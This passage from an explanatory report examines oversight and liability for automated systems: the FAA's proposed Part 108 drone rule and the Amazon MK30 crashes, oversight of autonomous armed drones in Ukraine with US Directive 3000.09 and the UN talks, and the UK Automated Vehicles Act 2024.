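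Zipline has by far the longest record. It began delivering blood to hospitals in Rwanda in 2016 and announced its two-millionth delivery in January 2026. It says its drones have flown about 125 million miles without seriously injuring anyone. Wing has made several hundred thousand deliveries, and Amazon far fewer. A drone can also do a lot of damage without hitting anybody. In 2022, a Wing drone came down on power lines near Brisbane and cut off electricity to about 2,000 customers.

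The FAA still grants permissions one at a time. In November 2026 it allowed the drone company Skyways to fly from the Louisiana coast to a Shell platform in the Gulf, using a waiver power that Congress created in 2024, according to dpa-AFX's *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026).

### The state of the new rule

The FAA (2025) published its proposal for Part 108 on 7 August 2025. Congress had required a final rule within 16 months of the proposal, by 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July. The FAA had not published that version, so nobody outside government could tell how it differed from the proposal.

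The final rule could differ a good deal from the proposal. DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules Part 108 explained* (2025) points out that the FAA dropped a major requirement from its earlier rule on remote identification of drones after the public objected.

| | Part 107 | Part 108 as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Person overseeing the flight | Certificated pilot | Flight coordinator, with no pilot certificate |
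| Distance | Within sight | Out of sight, at or below 400 feet |
| Drones per person | One, unless the FAA grants a waiver | No fixed number |
| Controls | Usually joysticks | Simple commands only |
| Responsible to the FAA | Pilot | Company |
| Maximum weight | Under 55 pounds | 1,320 pounds for some uses |

Companies would need either a permit or a certificate. A permit for package delivery would cover up to 100 drones of no more than 55 pounds each, Supply Chain Dive reports. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate, which involves a closer FAA review and a formal system for managing safety. Amazon's current drone, the MK30, weighs roughly 80 pounds with its load, so Amazon would need a certificate no matter how few it flew.

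### A supervisor, a coordinator and no pilot

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two jobs. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including staff training. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, though both would have to pass security checks.

The coordinator would have much less control than a Part 107 pilot. The proposal rules out designs that rely on a stick, pedals, a throttle or hobbyists' joysticks. A coordinator could press a button or touch a screen to change the drone's speed, height or heading, but the drone would fly itself. This is closer to Waymo's remote assistance than to Tesla's remote driving, except that a coordinator could order an immediate change of course. Removing the joystick prevents a clumsy or delayed hand movement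 from causing a crash, but it leaves the coordinator with few ways to help a drone whose automation has failed.

Sources disagree on whether every operation would need a coordinator. The FAA lists a coordinator as a requirement for certificated operators, while DroneXL reads the proposal as requiring one only if the manufacturer's operating instructions do. On that reading, a manufacturer could design a drone to fly with nobody monitoring it, provided the FAA accepted the design. If nobody could intervene either, the flight would meet the European Union's definition of autonomous. The supervisor would still be responsible for the flight, but might not know anything was wrong until after the drone had come down.

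The proposal sets no general limit on how many drones one coordinator may manage. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) summarises section 108.210(b) as barring anyone from managing more drones than they can handle safely, both in normal flight and in emergencies. DroneXL says the manufacturer would specify whether a coordinator could oversee several drones, and the FAA says it would judge proposals to fly several at once case by case. A fixed limit would be easier to enforce, but it would apply equally to drones that need help every few minutes and drones that need it once a month.

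Coordinators would need at least five hours' experience with the model of drone in the previous year. They could be on duty for no more than 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with 10 hours' continuous rest before a shift. Aurora's remote assistants have no comparable federal limit.

### From the pilot to the company

The FAA says it is proposing these changes because the aircraft will do most of what a pilot used to do. It therefore plans to "shift certain operating responsibilities from individuals to organizations", in a passage that DroneXL quotes. The FAA can take action against a pilot who flies dangerously under Part 107, whereas under Part 108 it would look first to the company that chose the drone, wrote the procedures and decided how many people to employ.

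This improves on the Tempe case, in which prosecutors charged the safety driver and cleared Uber. A company that puts one coordinator in charge of too many drones could not easily blame the coordinator for missing a warning. However, the proposal also calls the operations supervisor "directly responsible for and the final authority" on safe operation. A supervisor with that responsibility but no power over the budget could take the blame for the company's decisions. The FAA could reduce this risk by checking that supervisors have the authority to ground the fleet.

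Part 108 concerns a company's duties to its regulator, so someone hurt by a falling drone would still generally have to bring a claim for negligence or product liability.

The proposed reporting rules are stronger than those for driverless cars, which don't require companies to report mileage. Drone companies would have to tell the FAA how many hours each drone had flown, and report unplanned landings, loss of control or communication, and any damage over $500. The FAA could use the flight hours to calculate failure rates for every operator, and publishing those rates would let outsiders compare Amazon with Zipline.

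### How many drones one person can handle

Researchers who study teams of robots use a simple formula for the number of machines one person can manage, which they call fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed the idea in the early 2000s:

fan-out = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time each interaction takes) + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for 10 minutes before it needs attention, and dealing with it takes 30 seconds. While it flies unattended, the coordinator has time to deal with 20 others, so the fan-out is 21 drones. If bad weather makes each interaction last two minutes, the fan-out drops to 6. Better automation raises the fan-out by letting drones fly unattended for longer, and a clearer screen raises it by shortening each interaction.

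The result of 21 drones per coordinator is an upper limit, because it assumes that each drone needs help just as the coordinator finishes with the previous one. The coordinator would be busy every second of the shift. Real requests come at irregular times, so the following figures use a standard queueing formula with random timing and the same two averages, 10 minutes and 30 seconds.

| Drones per coordinator | Requests that find the coordinator busy | Average wait |
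|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 percent | 7 seconds |
| 10 | 42 percent | 19 seconds |
| 21 | 84 percent | 95 seconds |

At 60 mph a drone covers more than a mile and a half in 95 seconds. In the 2000s Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, and Paul Mitchell worked on the formula for how many machines one person can manage. They added waiting time, including the time a person takes to notice that a machine needs help and work out what is going on. Each addition lowers the number of machines.

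The formula is least useful when something affects every drone at once, such as a thunderstorm or a lost data link. If 21 drones need a minute of help each, one at a time, the last one waits 20 minutes. Waymo's shared pool of remote staff had the same weakness in the San Francisco power cut, but the stalled taxis could stand still while they waited. A hovering drone drains its battery, and one near the end of its trip may not have 20 minutes left.

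A safe ratio of drones to coordinators depends mainly on what a drone does when no coordinator responds. If it can reliably return to base or land somewhere clear, the company loses time and deliveries when many drones are waiting for help. Even five drones may be too many for one coordinator if a person has to choose each landing place. The FAA's case-by-case approach makes sense only if it includes testing coordinators with several drones failing at once, since almost any ratio will work when few drones need help.

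### Who gives way

Pilots have traditionally given way according to how well each aircraft can manoeuvre. An aeroplane yields to a glider, and both yield to a balloon, which can do little except climb or descend. Drones yield to all other aircraft. Part 108 would partly replace this order with one based on whether an aircraft broadcasts its position by radio, usually through a system called ADS-B Out.

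Under FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that summarises the proposal, a drone would have right of way over a crewed aircraft except in four cases:

- the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position, through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative;
- it is in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busier airports;
- it is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
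- it is over the most densely populated areas.

A crop-spraying plane over a field in Kansas with no transmitter would therefore have to avoid a delivery drone.

More than half of roughly 3,100 public comments mentioned this proposal. AOPA (2025), the main American association of private pilots, told the FAA that the agency had misunderstood how many crewed aircraft fly at low altitude. A coalition including firefighting, agricultural and medical pilots, balloonists and parachutists joined AOPA in objecting. General Aviation News (2025) reported that the Experimental Aircraft Association, another pilots' group, noted that a balloon might be unable to avoid a drone even with plenty of warning.

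Closing speed and drone size also support the pilots' argument. FAA guidance allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and avoid it. If a plane at 140 mph meets a drone at 60 mph head on, they close at 293 feet a second, so the pilot has to spot the drone about 3,700 feet away. At that distance, a drone five feet across looks as big as a one-millimetre dot at arm's length. Drones broadcast an identification signal, but DroneXL says crewed aircraft have no way to receive it.

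The drone may not detect the plane either. Outside the busiest airspace and the most densely populated areas, the proposal would not require drones to detect aircraft that are not broadcasting their position. If a plane has no transmitter, its pilot could be the only one with a duty to avoid a collision, despite having almost no chance of seeing the drone. Giving the drone right of way would settle who was at fault after a crash but do little to prevent one.

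Both remedies open to the FAA cost money. The first is to fit drones with sensors that can detect aircraft not broadcasting their position. These add weight and expense to every drone, and several commenters called them prohibitively expensive and unproven. Zipline's microphones are evidence that such sensors can work, although they may not suit every operator. Companies already flying told Aerospace America that they were unsure what equipment would satisfy the rule. The other remedy is to make every low-flying aircraft broadcast its position. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but decided against it because of the cost to pilots.

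In January 2026 the agency reopened comments for 14 days to ask about cheaper, portable transmitters. Many commenters already favoured them. The Experimental Aircraft Association wanted the devices to use little power and keep the pilot anonymous, and argued that drones should detect and avoid other aircraft everywhere. A smaller group thought drone companies should bear more of the cost because they were the newcomers.

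Requiring portable transmitters at low altitude, while keeping the old rule that drones yield, would probably prevent more collisions than changing the right of way. Transmitters can fail, though, and a pilot who does not know his has failed will expect the drone to yield. The FAA asked whether the devices could warn of a fault, which suggests it had noticed this problem. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

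### The risk to people on the ground

Delivery drones fly over people who have not agreed to the risk. A rough estimate of the danger is the product of three numbers: how often a drone falls, the area it hits and the number of people per unit of area.

Take a drone that fails once in 10,000 flight hours, or 0.0001 times an hour. When it falls, it hits anyone within an area of 10 square metres. The neighbourhood has 1,000 people per square kilometre, which is 0.001 per square metre. The expected number of people struck per flight hour is

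0.0001 × 10 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one person for every million hours of flight.

The calculation overstates the risk by assuming that every failure causes an uncontrolled fall and that everyone is outdoors. Many drones can glide, land on their remaining motors or open a parachute, and most people are under a roof most of the time. The calculation also assumes that people are spread evenly, which understates the risk if the route crosses a school playground at lunchtime. It leaves out harm after the impact, such as a battery fire or a driver swerving.

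The European Union's standard method for assessing riskier drone flights, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), aims for no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The example would just meet that target even if every person struck died. SORA scores the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, gives credit for measures such as parachutes, and sets how reliable the operation must be, so operators don't have to do this multiplication for each flight. Part 108 would similarly set stricter requirements as population density rises, using five categories, and would ban flights over concerts, sporting events and crowded parks.

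Zipline's record is too short to confirm that its fleet meets such a target. Its 125 million miles, at about 60 mph, amount to some two million flight hours. By the earlier calculation for deaths involving Waymo, a fleet would need about three million hours without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate was below one per million hours. Much of Zipline's flying has also been over rural Africa, where a falling drone is less likely to hit anyone.

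A small risk per hour adds up over many flights. Amazon has said it wants to deliver 500 million packages a year by drone by the end of the decade. If each flight took 12 minutes, that would be 100 million flight hours, and at the rate in the example the drones would strike 100 people a year. If vans delivered the same packages and drove half a mile for each, they would travel 250 million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and at that rate the vans would be in about 940 injury crashes a year. On these figures drones would hurt far fewer people, although a heavy object falling from 200 feet is likely to do more harm than a typical road crash. The comparison also depends on the assumed failure rate. If drones failed ten times as often, the number of people they struck would be about equal to the number of van injury crashes.

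### Two crashes in the rain

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing MK30 drones in light rain at Pendleton, Oregon, when one switched off its motors at 217 feet and fell to the ground. Minutes later, another did the same at 183 feet. Nobody was hurt.

According to NTSB records, both crashes resulted from false readings by the lidar that measured each drone's height above the ground. A software update had made such readings more likely in rain. Because of them, each drone's software registered a landing and cut the power, as it should when a drone is on the ground.

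The previous model could also detect a landing with squat switches, metal prongs on its underside that pressed in when it touched the ground. Bloomberg, which reviewed the NTSB's documents, reported in May 2025 that Amazon had left these switches off the MK30. Amazon denied that this made the drone less safe, saying the MK30 was more reliable than its predecessor and met the FAA's requirements. That may be true overall, but because only contact with the ground presses the switches, they would have contradicted the lidar in both crashes. If the software had required both to agree before stopping the motors, the motors would have kept running.

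A coordinator could not have helped, because something dropped from 217 feet hits the ground in under four seconds, at up to 80 mph. As Bainbridge warned, only a reliable automatic response can deal with a failure this fast. Part 108 would rely on such responses, so the FAA's checks on sensors, software updates and backups matter more than the skill of the person watching.

Amazon stopped its drone deliveries in January 2025 and resumed them about two months later, after changing the software. It attributed the pause mainly to the possibility that dust in Arizona could also cause false height readings, rather than to the Pendleton crashes. Either dust or rain could make the software misjudge the drone's height, and every MK30 had that software.

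### The crane in Tolleson

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones flying the same route in Tolleson, Arizona, hit the boom of the same crane a few minutes apart. Amazon suspended flights there and resumed them within days.

The second collision is more troubling because the first drone had already disappeared from its route when the second arrived. One drone may fail to detect a thin boom or cable, but a system that held back every other drone on the route after an unexplained loss would have prevented the second collision. Such a system needs no extra sensors and very little labour, and it would delay only a few parcels. Part 108 would make companies report such losses to the FAA, but a report that arrives days later is too late to stop a drone flying two minutes behind the one that was lost.

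Amazon said it had added closer visual inspections of the landscape to look for moving obstructions such as cranes. Construction sites change from day to day, so someone will have to keep inspecting them.

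## Armed drones in Ukraine: fewer people for each aircraft

The armies fighting in Ukraine also want one person to handle several drones, though for different reasons from Amazon's. Soldiers are scarce, and the enemy tries to jam the radio link to every aircraft. Many of the drones carry explosives, so a drone can work as designed and still kill the wrong people.

Small drones take a lot of labour. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American research institute CSIS, estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. It puts the usual crew for a strike by one small drone at three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. According to a guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, training one operator for a traditional remotely piloted weapon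 takes three to four weeks.

### What the software does and what people decide

Militarnyi's *Drone swarm technology is being developed in Ukraine*, which relays a Reuters report, describes three kinds of automation. Navigation software helps a drone hold its course when jamming blocks satellite signals or the pilot's commands. Target-following software keeps a drone heading for an object a person has chosen. Group-control software divides the work among several drones, so another can take over if one drops out.

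CSIS describes navigation aids and target recognition as routine in Ukraine, but it is inconsistent about full autonomy. It says that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything itself, and later that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems".

Operators using group-control software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer still select the area and authorise an attack once a target has been identified, according to The Decoder. The drones then coordinate which one attacks and when. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kuprienko, says in Mind's *Lords of the Swarm* that a person should be responsible for key decisions. A headline in Ukraine's Arms Monitor quotes the company's goal as replacing "all UAV operators". The two statements are compatible if the company means to replace the people who fly the drones but keep somebody to authorise strikes.

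Target-following software is often meant to let a drone continue its attack after the operator loses contact, whereas a Waymo taxi that loses its connection should pull over. The jamming that makes this software useful also stops the operator from calling off the attack. Both armies also counter jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, but each of these still needs a pilot.

### From nine people to three

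Defense One (2025) reported that Swarmer's software reduces the crew for a mission from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and a drone operator. Missions typically use three drones. If the nine-person crew also flew three drones, the software cut the crew from three people per drone to one. If the same three people flew eight drones, there would be fewer than 0.4 people per drone. The full crew may be larger than three, because CSIS also counts an engineer and a commander.

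Most of the public claims come from people with an interest in the software or have no clear source.

| Claim | Origin |
|---|---|
| The crew falls from nine to three | Press reports on Swarmer's software; original source unclear |
| One unit used the software over 100 times in a year | A Ukrainian officer |
| Swarmer's products have flown over 10,000 missions | A press report that gives no source |
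| The software can launch 100 drones | Swarmer; tests have reportedly reached 25 |
| A person makes the final decision to strike | Swarmer |

None of these reports describes an independent check. Several, including Cherevko's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) and The Decoder's report, repeat the same *Wall Street Journal* article of September 2025, so their agreement adds little evidence. The officer's figure in Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* is more believable than the talk of thousands of drones attacking at once, because it is modest and specific.

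Swarmer's immediate aim is to make the most of Ukraine's limited manpower, according to The Air Current's *Company profile Swarmer*. Under the fan-out formula, one operator can handle more drones if each can be left alone for longer, but in an attack the operator's attention is also a safeguard for civilians.

### Approval given in advance

A pilot who steers a drone by video can turn it away if a child runs into view. An operator who approves a target and then leaves the drone to follow it may not be able to, and one who approves an area may never see the target. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

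An operator's approval is based on what they knew when they gave it, and that information goes out of date. Suppose the operator has checked that an area is empty, and civilians then enter it at random, at an average rate of *r* an hour. The chance that at least one has entered within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*rt*).

| Time since approval | One arrival an hour | Area ten times larger, ten arrivals an hour |
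|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8 percent | 57 percent |
| 30 minutes | 39 percent | 99 percent |
| 2 hours | 86 percent | Nearly 100 percent |

Real civilians flee fighting or come in groups to help the wounded, so they do not arrive at random. The formula still shows why a limit on time achieves little without a limit on area, since approving ten times the area adds as much risk as waiting ten times as long.

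Approval to attack one particular tank stays valid longer, because the drone follows the tank wherever it goes. Even so, the tank may drive into a village, or its crew may climb out and surrender. An army could make approvals expire after a few minutes, but renewing one requires a working link. If jamming has cut the link, the drone would have to abandon the attack, and a commander who is short of drones will be tempted to let it continue.

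Human approval can also provide little oversight from the start if operators approve a computer's recommendations automatically, a risk that Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) describes. The NTSB found the same complacency in Tempe. During the first 24 hours of the United States' war with Iran, American forces reportedly used a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people could have shared the checking, so the rate alone does not show that the checking was careless.

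### Directive 3000.09

American policy on these weapons is in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current public text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". The directive does not bind Ukraine or Russia, but its definitions help classify the weapons used in their war.

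Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So a drone that homes in on a tank its operator chose is semi-autonomous, even with its link cut, while a drone sent to find and attack any tank of that model in a valley is autonomous. The European definition for civilian drones would class the first drone as autonomous once its link was cut, because that definition depends on whether the pilot can still intervene.

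Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before forces use them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are certain supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming objects. The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only those that target equipment, so an autonomous weapon built to select people as targets needs the full review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

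The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within a period and area that match the operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions. This rule directly addresses the problem of approvals going out of date, but the people who plan the attack set the length of the period and the size of the area.

A Pentagon official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The published text does not require this, and it sets out a process for approving weapons that select their own targets. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies the review. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strict the review is.

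On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The Pentagon had not released the update by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, and no later release has been confirmed. Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary in a letter that a hurried revision could shorten testing and limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

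In April the Pentagon also revised its doctrine on choosing targets, without announcing the change, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text, which suggests where the policy is heading, describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Monitoring is a weaker safeguard than requiring approval, because an attack goes ahead unless somebody notices a problem in time.

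CSIS wants the new directive to cover software that chooses targets and directs other weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. This would close a gap in the present definitions, which let software propose hundreds of targets without triggering the senior review as long as an operator decides which ones to select, however little time they have.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, wants a binding treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that directly target people. For other autonomous weapons, it has since 2021 recommended limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of an attack, and on use where civilians are present. It also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time. The American directive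 has similar limits on time and area but allows weapons that target people if they pass the review.

Governments have discussed such rules for 13 years, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts settled on elements for a possible agreement. IANS, relaying *The Washington Post*, reports that American and Russian diplomats first removed several safeguards from the draft. One would have required a person to review military targets identified by AI before an attack, and others would have required weapons to be predictable and reliable. The final text still called for human control and judgment.

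Member states met again in Geneva in November. More than 100 countries supported a new treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine was among the states that supported a binding agreement or were willing to accept one. Russia obstructed the talks, and the United States also opposed binding rules. The meeting ended on 21 November and gave experts two years to draft an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had backed negotiations.

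Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for landmines in 1997. That would avoid a Russian veto but would not bind Russia. In 2025 Ukraine moved to free itself from the landmine treaty, which Russia had never joined, so a treaty restraining only one side of this war might not last.

### Who is responsible for an unlawful attack

The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. The people who plan and carry out an attack must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions. Prompt Media reports the UN's view that states and individuals cannot transfer this responsibility to a machine.

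An operator who deliberately sends a drone against civilians commits a war crime, whether a person or software steers it. A war crime is much harder to establish if the operator approved an area for attack, honestly believing it was empty. Carelessness is not generally enough for a war crime, whereas Arizona prosecutors could charge Vasquez with negligent homicide.

A commander is responsible for unlawful orders, and for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates that the commander knew or should have known about. Software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to focus on the commander's own decisions, such as ordering a drone into an inhabited town when it was known to mistake buses for troop carriers. The drone's records could be essential evidence, but the army that launched it usually holds them.

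A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and owes compensation for them, even if no individual is guilty. Victims can seldom enforce this duty themselves. Since 2024, people in Ukraine have been able to record losses in a Register of Damage set up through the Council of Europe. They do not have to prove that a drone was defective, but the register only records claims and covers only harm for which Russia is responsible.

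Product liability helps very few victims, because a weapon that destroys what it was aimed at is not defective and courts are reluctant to examine combat decisions. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes*, equipped with the partly automated Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Relatives sued the US government and companies that had built Aegis, alleging that it was defective. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992, holding in effect that nobody owed a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the military directed force in combat. The companies therefore did not have to answer the kind of claim that Benavides's family brought against Tesla. The families received money through a 1996 settlement with Iran, in which the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million.

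Companies can try to restrict how armies use their products. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, published in Arms Control Today, reports that Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its AI models in fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in early 2026.

### Whether automation protects or endangers civilians

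Automation could spare some civilians. A drone that loses its link near the end of a flight may drift off course and explode in a house, while one with target-following software is more likely to reach the tank its operator chose. Software does not panic or seek revenge, and designers could make it abandon an attack when the target is uncertain.

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons risk indiscriminate attacks and weaker accountability. Software may also mistake a civilian for a soldier, and every drone running it may repeat the mistake, just as Waymo's cars repeated an error at closed freeway lanes.

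Needing fewer people for each mission creates a further danger, because an army can attack more often. Even a more precise weapon can then lead to more civilian deaths. If a mission needs three people instead of nine, the same nine people can run three missions at once, and total civilian harm would stay the same only if each mission harmed a third as many civilians. An army short of drones or targets would not triple its attacks, but one short mainly of people might come close.

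Keeping a person in control does not guarantee restraint either. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians with drones in Kherson province, and that these killings were crimes against humanity. The operators could see their targets on live video. Software that blocked attacks on unarmed people might have saved some of the victims, but the army that sent the drones would have had little reason to install it.

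The public evidence cannot show which effect is larger. A fair comparison would need to know how many attacks piloted and automated drones each carried out and how many civilians each harmed, much as a crash rate needs mileage. No army publishes those figures. Investigators can often establish that a drone killed somebody, but the wreckage may not show whether a pilot or software guided it at the end. Armies hold much of the video and flight data that would show this, and they have military and legal reasons to keep it secret.

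## The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and who pays for a crash

People injured by armed drones rarely get compensation. People injured in road crashes have a better chance, but they may wait years for a court to decide who owes them money. Tesla was still appealing against the Florida verdict more than seven years after Naibel Benavides Leon died. Britain has tried to settle who pays before driverless cars become common there. Its 2024 Act requires a named company to take responsibility for how each vehicle drives, and a 2018 Act makes the vehicle's insurer pay injured people first.

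### The companies that answer for the driving

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle that can travel autonomously, safely and legally in at least some circumstances. Each authorisation lists the places and conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself, much like SAE's operating domain. It also specifies whether a person must be in charge. A car could have a motorway feature that needs somebody in the driver's seat and a parking feature that does not.

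Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle still drives safely and legally. This will probably be the maker of the car or its software. A journey with nobody in charge also needs a licensed operator, which must detect and deal with problems on the way. Remote assistants would normally work for the operator. The Act does not stop one company from holding both roles, as Waymo might, since it develops its own software and runs its own fleet.

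| Person or company | Responsible for |
|---|---|
| Self-driving entity | How the vehicle drives |
| Licensed operator | Detecting and handling problems when nobody is in charge |
| User-in-charge | Being fit to drive, and taking over when the vehicle asks |
| Passenger in a driverless taxi | Nothing to do with the driving |

If an authorised vehicle does something that would be a traffic offence if a human were driving, the government can order the self-driving entity to prevent a repeat, compensate road users or pay a fine. Regulations will set the maximum fine and may tie it to the company's turnover, which could make it far larger than the $300 per citation that Waymo faced over school buses. The transport secretary can also suspend an authorisation after a single offence. Compensation can cover "inconvenience or annoyance", so it might go to drivers stuck behind illegally stopped taxis,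 as happened during San Francisco's power cut. But victims would depend on the government to order it.

### The occupant's immunity

Under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives while the authorised system is engaged. They otherwise count as the driver, so someone too drunk to drive would still be breaking the law. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls or a car they leave parked illegally.

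The immunity can also end when the vehicle signals the person to take over. The signal must be noticeable, including to people with disabilities, and must leave enough time to prepare. Once that time runs out, the person is again liable for the driving. However, the vehicle must deal safely with someone who fails to respond. If it fails to do so and an offence results, the person keeps the immunity.

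These rules apply only to an authorised vehicle that needs no monitoring, so they would not have protected Vasquez, whose job was to monitor a test car, or George McGee, who was using driver assistance. A company or person who uses a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it can face up to two years in prison, unless the vehicle has both an authorised system and a licensed operator. If the vehicle kills someone, the maximum sentence is life.

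### The careful and competent driver

The government must write a statement of safety principles before it can authorise any vehicle. Under the Act, the statement must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use improves road safety in Great Britain overall. A fleet that replaced many drunk and tired drivers could improve overall road safety while still driving less safely than a careful and competent human. Waymo's comparison with average drivers would therefore be weak evidence that its cars are as safe as careful and competent drivers.

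The National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* lists the draft statement's ten principles, which include predicting hazards, behaving predictably and responding safely to emergency services. Any comparison with human drivers should use data from comparable places, which would make it harder to rely on results from Phoenix.

The draft describes behaviour and sets no numerical targets. The trade association techUK supports this choice in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, and calls the standard "a materially higher bar than the average driver". Avoiding a fixed crash rate makes sense at first, since a new fleet will not have driven far enough to prove one, but it also gives officials a lot of discretion over what a careful driver would have done. Clinch and Chamberlayne, lawyers at the firm Stewarts,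 wanted firmer wording. They argue in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that a duty to "be considerate around" cyclists and pedestrians sounds weaker than the standard in the Act.

### False or missing safety information

The Act makes it an offence for a self-driving entity or operator to give the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to leave out safety information that a rule or official notice requires. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, but the company would have a defence if it proved that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

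This would have mattered in a case like Cruise's, where the company's intent was in dispute. Cruise would have struggled to show that it took every reasonable precaution before sending NHTSA reports that left out the dragging.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk that later kills or seriously injures somebody. Cruise's omissions came after the woman was injured, so the longer sentence could have applied only if the same risk had later killed or seriously injured somebody else.

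Regulations may require each company to nominate a person responsible for its safety information. If the company committed the offence, that person would also be guilty unless they could prove they had taken all reasonable precautions. Other senior managers would be guilty only if they consented to the offence or connived in it. A junior nominee could therefore become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the executives. The nominee must agree to the role, but the government could protect them better by requiring companies to choose somebody with the authority to stop a misleading report.

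### What applies now

| Rules | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Insurer pays first, under the 2018 Act | In force since April 2021, for vehicles on a government list |
| Permits for driverless passenger services | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Statement of safety principles | Draft; Parliament must approve the final version |
| Authorisation, operator licences, occupant's immunity and safety-information offences | Passed but not in force; expected from late 2027 |
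| Insurers' access to vehicle data | Still to be settled in regulations |

Until the full system starts, companies can run driverless pilots under temporary rules. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) explains that a pilot vehicle needs approval, usually through a special order waiving construction rules it cannot meet, and must be on the government's list of self-driving vehicles. Companies must report safety incidents within 24 hours and follow up within 30 days. A taxi service also needs a permit from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, with the consent of the local taxi-licensing authority. Permits in this phase should last 12 to 18 months.

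Transport for London (TfL) is the licensing authority in London, but it can only agree to or refuse a permit that the national government grants. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) criticises this arrangement and calls for TfL to have the power to issue permits itself. The committee also doubts that safety results from American cities will carry over to London's streets.

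Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, with fifteen cars, according to The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026). TfL licensed them as ordinary private hire vehicles. Each car therefore has a driver who must stay ready to intervene and remains legally responsible for the journey, as Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. This means the service does not yet save any driving labour. In November no company had a permit to remove the driver, and Waymo's London launch had slipped from September to 2027, according to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*.

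### One crash, four sets of rules

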